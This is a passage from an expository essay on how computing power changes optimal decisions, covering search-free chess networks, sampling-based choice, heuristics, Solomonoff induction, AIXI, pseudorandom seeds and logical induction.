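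Training a program to play perfectly on a 9 × 9 board took about 10^16 operations, and each extra row and column multiplied this by seven. If that trend continued to a 19 × 19 board, 4 × 10^24 operations would be enough, less than a hundredth of the training computation for Grok 4. This is a long extrapolation, and nobody could check that the resulting play was perfect. But if the trend holds even roughly, present computers can achieve almost perfect play on a board this size, while solving the game by search is as hopeless as solving Go.

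In chess, researchers have tried to remove search during play. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had the search program Stockfish evaluate 15 billion moves for a twentieth of a second each, about 24 years of computing, and trained a network on the results. During play, the network evaluates each legal move once and picks the one it rates highest, without looking at any replies. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, but only 2,299 in a tournament of chess programs. Stockfish scored 2,711 in that tournament at the setting used to produce the training data.

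In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) advise against calling such networks grandmasters, because online ratings are much higher than over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls. They also found that training a network only on chess puzzles made it much better at puzzles but lowered its rating in games by about 260 points.

Better network designs further reduce the computation needed for each move. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that reached 2,374 on the same tournament scale with 7.6 billion operations per move, compared with 427 billion for the network of Ruoss and colleagues. The improvement came from a new idea and different training rather than from more computing power.

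Search still adds a lot of strength when there is time for it. In the same tournament, the program Leela Chess Zero scored 2,292 when it played its network's top-ranked move, and 2,858 when it searched 400 times per move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, both with search. The best available method is a trained network alone when there is very little time per move, and search guided by a trained network when there is more.

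A network without search can also fail to finish a game it is winning. If several moves have an estimated winning chance of nearly 100%, the network of Ruoss and colleagues may switch between plans and make no progress. They had to use Stockfish to choose among such moves. Shannon's exact method avoids this because it includes the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move in the position. A position then counts as won only if the win can come before the fifty-move rule makes the game a draw.

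### When deeper search gives worse moves

In 1979 the computer scientist Dana Nau proved that in some games, searching deeper makes a program's choices less reliable. Suppose every position offers two moves, and whether a position is won or lost is independent of the positions around it. If wins are equally common at every depth, 62% of positions are wins for the player to move. Now suppose the program misjudges 1% of the positions where its search stops.

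A position is lost if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. The program has to judge both correctly to recognise this, so if its error rate is 1% at one level, it misjudges about 2% of lost positions one level up. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. In 76% of won positions there is only one such move, and if the program misjudges it, the win looks like a loss. When there are two, the program has to misjudge both to go wrong, so the error rate for won positions is about a quarter lower than at the level below. The error rate therefore grows by a factor of about 1.5 every two levels, rising from 1% to between 7% and 8% after ten levels.

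Most real games don't behave like this, because neighbouring positions are similar. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead after the next move, so the estimates for nearby positions support one another. Deeper search also finds checkmates, which need no estimate. Braun's chess program became stronger with every increase in search. But in 2010 Nau and colleagues found individual positions in two chess endgames and a version of the board game kalah where looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

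The best program for a faster computer can still stop at the shallower depth, so the extra speed does no harm in itself. But using that speed to search deeper can make the program play worse.

### Opponents who make mistakes

Minimax finds the best move against a perfect opponent. Shannon imagined two players with unlimited intellect who sit down and look at the pieces, and then either one resigns or they agree to a draw. If perfect play leads to a draw in chess, every move that keeps the draw has the same minimax value, so a move that sets a difficult trap scores no higher than one that gives the opponent no problems, even though the trap is better against a person.

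The checkers proof guarantees at least a draw, but it may not contain the moves needed to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. Takizawa likewise does not guarantee that the Othello program will take advantage of a blunder. Takizawa proposed calling a solution "semi-strong" if it always gives the best move from any position the program could reach, but finding one would take more computation.

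Even a strong solution can choose the wrong move against a fallible opponent. Suppose a player can take a certain draw or make a risky move that loses to only one reply and wins against any other. Minimax chooses the draw. But if a win is worth 1 point and a draw half a point, and the opponent has a 30% chance of finding the reply, the risky move is worth 0.7 points on average and the draw only 0.5. The best move can change with the opponent's computing power. If the opponent has a faster computer and finds the reply more than half the time, the draw is better.

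In Russell and Subramanian's terms, the opponent is part of the environment E, so the perfectly rational player for a tournament of fallible opponents would take into account how likely each mistake is, unlike a minimax player. Those probabilities can't be worked out from the rules of chess. Monroe and colleagues trained another network, Maia-3, to predict people's moves from their ratings and the recent positions. It predicted 57.1% of moves correctly in a test set of fast online games. A program with a model like this could estimate which traps are likely to work. Given only the rules, a computer with unlimited power could solve chess but could not work out which of its drawing moves a particular person would find hardest to answer.

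## Choosing between two options on a few samples

A driver heading for the airport can take a bridge or a tunnel and doesn't know which has less traffic. Even with unlimited computing power, the driver could choose wrongly, because the available facts only show which route is probably faster. One way to decide is to imagine how the traffic might be today, note which route would be faster, and repeat. In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) worked out how many times a person should repeat this if each repetition takes time.

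They call each imagined case a *sample*, and assume that each case comes to mind with the probability that the driver's knowledge gives it. Suppose the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. A driver who takes one sample picks the bridge 70% of the time and is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. A driver who follows the majority of three samples is right 61% of the time. With unlimited samples, the driver always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time.

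### The best number of samples

The driver doesn't know the 70% in advance. Suppose that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Then in k samples, every possible count in favour of the bridge, from 0 to k, is also equally likely. If j of the k samples favour one route, that route is really faster with probability (j + 1)/(k + 2), by a formula called Laplace's rule of succession. When k is odd, the size of the majority is equally likely to be any whole number from (k + 1)/2 to k, and its average is (3k + 1)/4. The majority is therefore right with probability

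(3k + 5) / (4(k + 2)).

Suppose a driver must choose between two options, only one of which will turn out to be correct, and the probability that it is the first is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the driver picks the option that most samples favor, the average chance of being correct is 0.667 with one sample, 0.700 with three and 0.714 with five, and it never exceeds 0.75. The mathematician Jacob Bernoulli estimated that it takes more than 25,000 samples to determine the probability of a two-way event precisely, but the driver only needs to know whether it is above or below one half.

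Suppose a person makes many such decisions and scores a point for each correct one. If acting on a decision takes *a* units of time and each sample takes one unit, the score per unit of time is the probability above divided by *a* + *k*.

| Time to act, in samples (a) | Best k | Chance of being right | Share of time spent thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 66.7% | 9% |
| 100 | 5 | 71.4% | 5% |
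| 1,000 | 17 | 73.7% | 2% |

For large a, the best k is close to √(a/3), so a driver who thinks a hundred times faster should take about ten times as many samples. Like the mail sorter, the driver uses most of the extra speed to act sooner. The extra speed changes the number of samples and sometimes also the action, because a driver who takes more samples picks the likelier route more often.

Taking one sample is best for any a between 3 and 39, and guessing is best below 3. For example, if sampling and acting each take one second, a person can make 100 guesses in 100 seconds and get about 50 right. Taking one sample before each decision leaves time for only 50 decisions, which cannot all be right. If a wrong choice loses a point instead of scoring nothing, guessing scores zero on average, and one sample is best until a reaches 9.

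Vul and colleagues speculate that a is near 10 in most laboratory tasks, where a trial lasts a few seconds and considering a possibility takes a few tenths of a second. Their conclusion also holds with better stopping rules. Someone who stops as soon as two samples agree is as accurate as someone who always takes three, and needs only 2.33 on average. The number of samples rises with the number of options, to as many as 75 for a choice among 32.

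There is some evidence that people decide using a few samples. Noah Goodman and colleagues analysed how more than 100 people sorted objects into two categories. The group's average answers matched Bayesian inference, which weighs every possible rule by how probable the evidence makes it, but each person's answers looked as if they came from one or a few rules. Vul and colleagues compared 25 studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two outcomes would come next. People's choices implied more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. But the researchers inferred the number of samples from how often people chose the likelier outcome, so any process that makes people more consistent when more money is at stake could also explain the correlation.

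### When a few samples miss a disaster

In the model, every mistake is equally bad. A gamble that wins 1 point with probability 0.999 and otherwise loses 10,000 points loses about 9 points on average. But a person who imagines five outcomes in proportion to their probability misses the large loss 99.5% of the time and accepts the gamble.

Taking more samples helps slowly, since even 1,000 samples include no disaster more than a third of the time. A better method is to imagine the disaster far more often than it happens, then correct for this by giving it less weight. If half of all samples are disasters, each should count for 1/500 of its loss, or −20 points, and each ordinary outcome should count about double, or +2. A person who takes five such samples and adds up their weighted values refuses the gamble unless all five are ordinary, which happens one time in 32.

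A small budget makes this change of method worthwhile. With unlimited samples, a person could use either method and reach the same decision. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this change of method explains why extreme events come to mind so easily, a tendency that psychologists usually regard as a bias. The method only helps someone who already has some idea which outcomes are extreme.

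### Simple rules and the cost of using them

People also use rules that involve no sampling. To guess which of two cities is larger, someone might check whether each is a capital, has a university or has a team in the top football league. With *take-the-best*, a person checks these cues in order of reliability, stops at the first one that differs between the cities, and chooses the city it favours. With *tallying*, a person counts the cues in favour of each city and ignores their reliability. The usual benchmark for both rules is a weighted sum, which gives more reliable cues more weight.

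Simple rules often give the same answer as a weighted sum. Suppose there are three cues and each favours one of two cities. The exact weights matter only in whether one cue outweighs the other two combined. If one does, as with weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weighted sum always agrees with that cue. If none does, as with weights of 4, 3 and 2, it always agrees with the majority.

When the rules do disagree, the best one depends on how quickly cues can be checked relative to acting. In the second case, suppose that the weighted sum is always correct and that each cue is equally likely to favour either city, whatever the others show. One cue alone is then right 75% of the time. A tally is always right and needs 2.5 cues on average, since the third is unnecessary when the first two agree. If checking a cue takes one unit of time and acting takes *a* units, guessing is best when *a* is below 2, a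 single cue when *a* is between 2 and 3.5, and a tally when *a* is above 3.5. One program covers all three methods by checking cues until *n* of them agree, where *n* is 0, 1 or 2.

*Resource-rational analysis* turns this kind of comparison into a way of studying the mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply bounded optimality to people and define the best mental procedure h for a situation as

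h* = argmax_h (E[u(result)] − E[cost]),

where E means the expected value, u(result) is the utility of the decision that h produces, and the cost is what the person could have achieved with the same time and mental effort elsewhere. Researchers first define the problem and assume a set of basic mental operations, each with a cost. They then calculate the best procedure, compare it with what people do, and revise the assumptions if the two disagree.

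In the last step, a researcher who keeps adjusting the costs could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and Griffiths present the approach as a method for generating hypotheses and think it is too early to know how well people meet the standard. People can also think for too long. In experiments where they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than the best stopping rule requires.

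### Which rule suits which limit

Falk Lieder and colleagues had a computer search for the best strategies when each mental operation takes time. The search found guessing, take-the-best, and a new mixture of take-the-best and Simon's satisficing, according to *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2022).

Binz and colleagues limited storage instead of time. They trained a neural network on thousands of random tasks in which it had to choose the better of two options described by four numerical features. Each task had ten rounds, with feedback after each, and the importance of the features changed from task to task. Training minimised

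prediction error + β × description length,

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network. At β = 0 storage is free, and a higher β favours simpler networks.

With β = 0.01, the rule the network learned depended on the information it had beforehand. If it had the features' order of importance, it relied on the most important one. If it had only the information that higher values were always better, it weighted all features equally. If it had neither, it learned a separate weight for each feature. With no penalty on storage, the network tended to use the simple rules in the first few rounds and then increasingly used separate weights.

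Binz and colleagues then gave people the same kind of task, presented as a sports competition between aliens.

| What participants knew | Prediction | Participants who fitted it |
|---|---|---|
| order of importance | single best feature | 23 of 28 |
| higher values are better | equal weights | 24 of 24 |
| neither | separate weights | 22 of 27 |

The third result is the least comparable with the others, because many people did little better than chance with four features and the researchers had to reduce the number to two. In all three experiments, the people whose choices fitted a simpler network also answered faster. In *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, Binz and Endres (2019) had found similar differences between people who chose repeatedly between two options with unknown rewards.

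These experiments varied what people knew, and only the simulations varied the storage limit. Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer tested the limit more directly. They classified 72% of participants as using take-the-best when working memory was under heavy load, but only 56% when it was not. Other studies found that when all the cues are in plain view, most people combine several of them very quickly.

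### Do simple rules win only because they are cheap?

*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) gives a different reason for using simple rules. It argues that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate even when computing power is not a constraint. The evidence includes tests on 20 real data sets, on subjects such as school dropout rates. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, while tallying and multiple regression, a standard way of estimating weights, used 7.7. Regression fitted the known data best but was the least accurate of the three on new cases.

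Their explanation is *overfitting*, in which a method with many adjustable weights also fits chance patterns in a small sample that don't recur. Suppose the true weight of a cue typically differs from 1 by 0.2. A rule that fixes the weight at 1 has an average squared error of 0.2² = 0.04. If an estimate from n observations has an average squared error of 1/n, then 10 observations give an error of 0.1 and 100 give 0.01. The fixed weight is therefore more accurate below 25 observations and the estimate is more accurate above 25, so the choice between them depends on the amount of data, not on computing power. *Learning From Small Samples* (Simsek and Buckmann, 2015) shows that people or programs can learn simple rules reasonably well from only a few examples.

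But regression is not the best use of unlimited computation. A Bayesian reasoner who knows that weights cluster around 1 can combine this knowledge with the data. If the weights and the noise follow normal distributions, the error is

1/(25 + n),

or 0.029 after 10 observations and 0.008 after 100, which beats both the fixed weight and the plain estimate. Parpart, Jones and Love (2017), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, show that simple rules correspond to infinitely strong prior beliefs and ordinary regression to none. Models with beliefs of intermediate strength did better than either in all their simulations.

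So Gigerenzer and Brighton are right that a more elaborate method can do worse even when computing power is unlimited. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that extra computing power cannot hurt someone solving a problem alone, because a faster computer can still run take-the-best. The Bayesian reasoner's advantage depends on roughly correct prior beliefs. Someone who wrongly believes that weights cluster around 3 could do worse than the simple rule.

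*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) argues that simple rules are optimal even with unlimited computation if a person is unsure how reliable the cues are. It reaches this result by measuring success as "expected free energy" instead of expected utility. Expected free energy adds a penalty for uncertainty about reliability. Under expected utility, a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by considering another cue, since it can give that cue no weight.

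An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying time and data independently. If people use simple rules to save effort, they should give them up when they have more time or memory, even with the same data. If the rules protect against overfitting, people should keep them however much time they have and give them up as data accumulates. Bröder and Schiffer's result supports the first explanation. So do the experiments by Binz and colleagues, in which participants kept the same rule through all ten rounds of a task, while the network with free storage moved away from the simple rules as it saw more data. But ten rounds provide little data, so a longer experiment would be a stronger test.

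### Why exact inference is hard, and approximation may not help

A computer can sometimes avoid sampling by examining every possibility. There are more than 100,000 ways to sort ten objects into groups. A person considering three a second would take about ten hours and should sample instead, but a laptop can do the exact calculation in a fraction of a second, so it should. With 100 objects there are more than 10^115 groupings, which is more than any computer could ever list, so sampling is again the natural choice.

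Some problems have shortcuts, but *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) proves that no fast shortcut works in general. For example, a regulator may have to decide from a test result whether a drug is safe. The regulator knows exactly how the test works and can describe it as a program that takes the drug's true state and a series of coin flips and outputs a result. To find the better decision, the regulator has to compare how many series of flips lead to the observed result if the drug is safe with how many do if it is dangerous. With 200 flips there are 1.6 × 10^60 series, and a star-powered computer would take about 50 billion years to go through them. The two counts may differ by only one, so the regulator may need exact counts.

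Liu shows that no fast method can choose the best action after every possible result unless one action is best in every state. A method is "fast" if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the test's description. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists believe, that no fast method can tell whether most of a circuit's possible inputs make it output 1.

Even an approximately optimal decision can be hard to find. Suppose a correct decision is worth 10 and a wrong one is worth 5. The regulator can guarantee at least 50% of the best achievable payoff by always making the same decision. But if P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check, no fast deterministic method can guarantee 51% after every test result, even when the test has only two possible results.

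Sampling fails here because the regulator would have to run the test on imaginary drugs until the observed result appeared. If only one series in 2^200 produces that result, it will almost certainly never appear. Such a result is also very unlikely in reality, so failing to interpret it lowers the average payoff very little. Liu proves that when the number of possible results is limited, sampling quickly gets close to the best average payoff. When a test has astronomically many possible results, every one of them can be rare. Under standard assumptions, no fast method is guaranteed to do better than ignoring the result in that case.

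These theorems concern the worst case, and most tests that regulators use are probably easier to interpret. But they show that Vul and colleagues' model assumes every sample takes the same time and comes from exactly the right distribution. In practice, producing one such sample can take a long chain of small steps. If a sample takes more than a third as long as acting, the best policy in their two-option model is to guess.

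### Deciding how long to think

The *value of a computation* is how much it should improve the decision, minus the value of the time it takes. When acting takes 100 units of time, the best policy earns 0.0068 points per unit, so the time for two more samples is worth 0.0136 points. Going from three samples to five raises the chance of being right by 0.0143, which is enough to justify the time. Going from five to seven raises it by only 0.0079, so the person should stop at five.

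A second sample doesn't improve a choice based on one sample, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie. A person who only ever considers the next sample would therefore stop at one, even when 17 would be best. To see the benefit of more samples, they have to plan at least two ahead, and planning also takes time.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) calls this kind of planning *meta-reasoning*. Meta-reasoning leads back to Selten's regress of deciding how to decide. Gigerenzer and Peter Todd raised a similar objection in 1999.

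Lieder and Griffiths reply that people seldom have to work out how to think, because evolution and learning have already done most of that work. This is a form of precomputation. People still have to recognise which stored rule fits a new situation, and Lieder and Griffiths suggest that they may need "heuristics for choosing heuristics" to do this. Binz and colleagues reply similarly, and point out that their participants did no better in later tasks than in earlier ones, as one would expect if they had learned their rules before the experiment. But neither reply explains in detail how people acquire such rules, or what they should do in a situation unlike any that they or their ancestors have met.

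In the sampling model, the regress matters little. If a is at least 3, a person who always takes one sample earns at least 8/9 of the best possible score, however fast they can think. Working out the ideal number of samples can therefore raise the score by at most 12.5%, so it isn't worth much time. This bound assumes that all mistakes are equally bad. In the gamble with the rare disaster, a person who takes one ordinary sample loses about 9 points per decision on average, and could avoid nearly all of that loss by learning to imagine disasters more often.

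## Predicting the next symbol in a sequence

A program predicting an unfamiliar sequence of 0s and 1s reads it one bit at a time and gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. It starts with no information about which patterns are likely, so however fast its computer is, it needs a rule for deciding which to expect.

### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method, now called *Solomonoff induction*, that treats every possible computer program as an explanation of the sequence. A program of ℓ bits gets the weight 2^−ℓ, which is also its share of computing time in Levin's universal search. To predict the next bit, the method discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far. The probability of a 1 is then the total weight of the remaining programs that print a 1 next, divided by the total weight of those that print either bit next. *Hierarchical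 Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) treats this method as the ideal solution for predicting a single sequence when computing power is unlimited.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. A 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 forever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. The shorter program has 16 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 16/17, or 94%. If the next bit is 0, the longer program no longer fits.

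The method has a strong guarantee. If a forecaster gives probability p to the bit that actually comes next, count the loss as log₂(1/p) bits. A forecast of one half always costs 1 bit, and a certain and correct forecast costs nothing. Now take any rival forecasting program, and let K be its length in bits. The rival is itself one of the explanations in the mixture, with weight 2^−K, so

probability Solomonoff induction gives the data ≥ 2^−K × probability the rival gives the data.

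Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of Solomonoff induction is at most K bits higher than the rival's. If the rival is a weather-forecasting program 10,000 bits long, its total loss can be at most 10,000 bits lower, even over a billion forecasts.

A similar bound limits the errors in the probabilities themselves. If a 1,000-bit program describes the process that generates the sequence, the inequalities in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) imply that Solomonoff induction's probabilities should be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 35,000 predictions on average, however long the sequence is. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), such bounds assume only that the sequence comes from some computable probability distribution. But K, the length of the shortest such program, depends on the programming language, and Young notes that a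 bad enough choice of language can make the bound arbitrarily large.

### Why no computer can run it

To find out which programs fit the data, a computer has to run them. Some run for a very long time without printing anything, and there is no general procedure for telling whether such a program will ever print another bit. As the computer runs more programs for longer, the total weight of those found to fit rises towards the right value, but nobody can tell how far it still has to go. Solomonoff induction therefore needs an infinite computer, unlike Shannon's exhaustive chess search, which would work on a finite one.

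*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this undermines the method as a foundation for artificial intelligence, since nobody can build a system that uses it. Solomonoff thought it could still serve as a "gold standard" for methods that people can use. It can do so only if coming closer to it makes predictions better.

Li and Teng show that an approximate predictor with a small extra loss also has a small extra squared error on average, but not for every source of data. Let η be the extra loss in bits, averaged over sources using Solomonoff's weights. With the same averaging, the extra squared error is at most a constant times η. For a single source of complexity K, it can be as large as a constant times η × 2^K.

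A predictor can come very close to the ideal by any average measure and still fail badly on a rare source. Suppose a predictor is perfect except after one particular opening, which has a probability of one in a billion. After that opening, it gives a probability of one half for each of the next million bits. This flaw adds at most 0.001 bits to its average loss, but if a source always begins with that opening, the predictor does no better than chance for a million bits in a row.

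### From predicting to acting

Hutter's AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that acts and receives rewards. AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards in response to its actions, and weights them by length (Yudkowsky, 2015). It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some time limit, assuming that it will keep choosing this way.

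AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff induction. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that an algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settled on AIXI's action, though nobody would know when they had settled. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that this is false for AIXI as usually defined. If two actions are equally good, for instance, the one that looks best can keep changing as the estimates improve.

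Hutter also designed a version that needs only a finite computer. AIXI-tl considers only programs of at most l bits, and lets each run for at most t steps per cycle, where a cycle is one observation and one action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward that will follow. AIXI-tl would always follow a program with inflated estimates, so it first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs proven never to overestimate. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

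This takes up to about t × 2^l steps per cycle. With programs of up to 100 bits, which is about 12 characters of text, and a billion steps for each, a cycle takes

10^9 × 2^100 ≈ 1.3 × 10^39 steps.

Colossus 2 would need about 14 billion years for one action, roughly the age of the universe. A star-powered computer would need a millisecond, but 5 × 10^19 years if the limit were 200 bits. Checking the proofs beforehand takes far longer, because a proof about a program is normally much longer than the program. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* uses AIXI-tl as an example of a computation so large that it might as well be infinite for practical purposes.

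Even on a large enough computer, AIXI-tl may overlook a good program if no provable estimate justifies the program's actions. It can also switch programs in the middle of a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game, usually a very difficult task.

### A string that only a large computer can predict

Hutter separated the amount of data an agent needs from the amount of computation it needs. One of his examples is a message encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. The rule for recovering the message from the encrypted text and the public key has a short description, so AIXI needs very little data to learn it. But following the rule means finding the prime factors of a very large number, which takes far too long on a real computer.

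The same separation can change what a predictor does. A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string that looks random. The one in JAX, a software library for machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. Suppose a predictor knows how the generator works but not its 128-bit seed. Before each bit of a million-bit string, the predictor can pay 60 cents to guess the bit, and it wins a dollar if it is right.

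There are 2^128, or 3.4 × 10^38, possible seeds. A predictor that can try them all watches the first bits without betting and crosses off every seed that would have produced different bits. Each new bit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 138 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about 0.1%. From then on, the predictor can forecast every bit and wins 40 cents each time, or almost $400,000 in all.

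A predictor that can try only a tiny fraction of the seeds should give each bit a probability of one half and refuse every bet. If it guessed anyway, it would lose an average of 10 cents per bet, or $100,000 over the whole string. The other predictor has the same data and the same goal but should bet, so the difference in computing power changes the best action.

If testing a seed takes 1,000 operations, the budgets given earlier lead to these times:

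| Computer | Every 128-bit seed | Every 256-bit seed |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 4 × 10^12 years | 10^51 years |
| Earth-sized molecular computer | 5 years | 2 × 10^39 years |
| Star-powered computer | 0.3 seconds | 4 × 10^30 years |
| One kilogram, all energy in use | under a nanosecond | 7 × 10^21 years |
| No limit | no time | no time |

For a 128-bit seed, the best choice changes from refusing the bet to accepting it somewhere between the largest data centre of 2026 and a computer the size of the Earth. For a 256-bit seed, even a star-powered computer should refuse. If every star in the observable universe powered a computer, together they could try all 256-bit seeds in about four million years, though the answer might take billions of years to arrive. Trying all 512-bit seeds would take more operations than Lloyd's limit of 10^120, so every physically possible computer should refuse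 the bet and only the unlimited predictor should accept it.

Even the predictor with unlimited computing power cannot forecast the first 128 bits or so, because it has to learn the seed from the string. Solomonoff's guarantee leads us to expect this, since the seed adds 128 bits to the length of the program that produces the string.

All of this assumes that no method is much faster than trying the seeds one by one. Cryptographers call a generator secure if no polynomial-time program can tell its output from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that this is equivalent to no such program being able to predict the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Secure generators exist only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all cryptographers believe these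 exist, but nobody has proved it. The definition also concerns seeds that grow without limit, so the table needs a stronger assumption about a particular generator at a particular seed length. A new way of attacking that generator could move the crossover down to present-day computers.

### Probabilities for facts there is no time to compute

The generator's seed determines every later bit, so the small predictor's answer of one half expresses uncertainty about the result of a calculation. Ordinary probability theory does not allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, the fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. In probability theory, a conclusion must be at least as probable as the statement it follows from, so a perfect reasoner must be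 as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

A reasoner without time to compute the digit has to break this rule. I. J. Good, who defined type II rationality, called estimates that change as a person thinks "dynamic probabilities". *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that such estimates cannot obey the standard axioms, because obeying them takes computation.

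Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the axioms with a condition about betting. Each mathematical claim has a share that is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a claim is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. A *trader* is any trading strategy that a program can calculate in polynomial time. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with limited possible losses can make unlimited profits by trading with it.

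Suppose a reasoner kept pricing claims of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. A trader could sell one share of each new claim. If a tenth of the claims are true, the trader would make an average of 10 cents a share, and its total profit would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore bring its prices down to about 10 cents, unless some efficient method can predict the digits better.

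To build such a reasoner, Garrabrant and colleagues combine more and more of the possible traders into one weighted mixture, with a cap on how much each can lose. On day n, the algorithm searches for prices at which the mixture gains no more than 2^−n dollars, however the claims turn out, so the mixture's total gains always stay below $1.

For each set of prices it considers, the algorithm checks every combination of true and false claims, and with 300 claims there are up to 2 × 10^90 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" and give no running time, because the running time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. They also proved that no program can calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a provable claim. If one could, a computer could run the inductor for that long and check the price to determine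 whether any given claim is provable, which no program can do.

Logical induction explains why one half can be a reasonable probability for a bit that is already determined, but it does not tell us what probability a particular computer should assign. Trying all 2^128 seeds takes a very long but fixed amount of time, so a trader can eventually finish the search. If the generator never stopped, a logical inductor would therefore have to predict it correctly in the long run. The logical induction criterion allows the probability to stay at one half only if the seeds keep getting longer.

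*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) deals with decisions directly. In one of its examples, an agent can take a sure 0.6 or receive the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. The only advice from standard decision theory is to calculate the digit and then choose. The paper's theory is for an agent that faces a long series of such choices and uses a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts the reward. The agent must not overestimate its own rewards on average. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of its predictions.

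They prove that such agents exist by holding an auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis can bid no more than its account contains, and the agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation. The auction then subtracts the predicted reward from that hypothesis's account and adds the actual reward. Small allowances let unsuccessful hypotheses bid again. A hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit and predicts a reward of 0.49 gains about 0.01 per test, so the agent learns to value that bet at very close to one half and takes the sure 0.6 instead.

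This agent needs only slightly more computation than the hypotheses it tests. If they take g(t) steps in round t, g(t) steps are not enough for the agent, but g(t) multiplied by a factor that grows as slowly as one likes is. Like a logical inductor, the agent only has to behave well in the long run, and it may do badly for any finite number of rounds.

The theory also handles a choice that unlimited computing power can't resolve. An agent can take a guaranteed reward of 0.5, or an option that gives 1 if the agent's own program would take the guaranteed reward in this situation and 0 otherwise. If the agent knew what it was going to choose, the other option would be better, so it cannot both know its choice and choose the best option. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agent learns to take the guaranteed reward almost every time.

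They also say that no theory can show how best to use a fixed budget, such as ten hours on a particular computer, on any problem we choose. Bounded optimality defines the best program for such a computer, but gives no way to find that program.

### Measuring complexity on a limited budget

If how random a string looks depends on the predictor's computing power, a measure of randomness should take that power into account. The usual measure, *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A million bits from the generator have a complexity of about 128 bits plus the length of the generator, perhaps 1,128 bits in total. This measures how random the string looks to a predictor with unlimited computing power.

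Levin's version adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If the generator takes a billion steps, this adds only 30 bits. Charles Bennett defined *logical depth* as the least time that any program close to the shortest needs to print the string. Logical depth is also small here, because a program containing the seed runs quickly. Both measures describe how hard the string is to produce once the seed is known, but the predictor's whole difficulty is finding the seed.

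Sunehag defines *work-bounded complexity* as the amount of extra information that a particular system needs to finish a task within a given amount of work. If a system searches for a secret of n bits and can afford w tests, it needs

n − log₂ w

bits of the secret, rounding up. In a year, Colossus 2 could test about 2^86 seeds at 1,000 operations each, so it would need 42 bits of a 128-bit seed as a hint, or 170 bits of a 256-bit one. An Earth-sized computer would need 3 bits and 131 bits. The same string is therefore more complex for a smaller computer, by an amount that one can calculate. But the formula describes this particular search, and a cleverer method might need a smaller hint.

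Sunehag also gives an example that, unlike a secure pseudorandom generator, has a shortcut for prediction. In a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, every cell changes at each step to 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and to 1 if it doesn't. Predicting one cell 1,024 steps ahead by simulation takes 524,800 updates. But when the number of steps is a power of two, as 1,024 is, most of the terms cancel. The cell will be 0 if it and the cell 1,024 places to its right started with the same value, and 1 if they didn't. This shortcut takes only a few lines of code. In Sunehag's terms, simulation is *grind*, and the shortcut gives the predictor more *grasp*.

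Finzi and colleagues measure how much a limited observer can learn from data. Among all programs P that run within a time limit, they choose the one that minimises

length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

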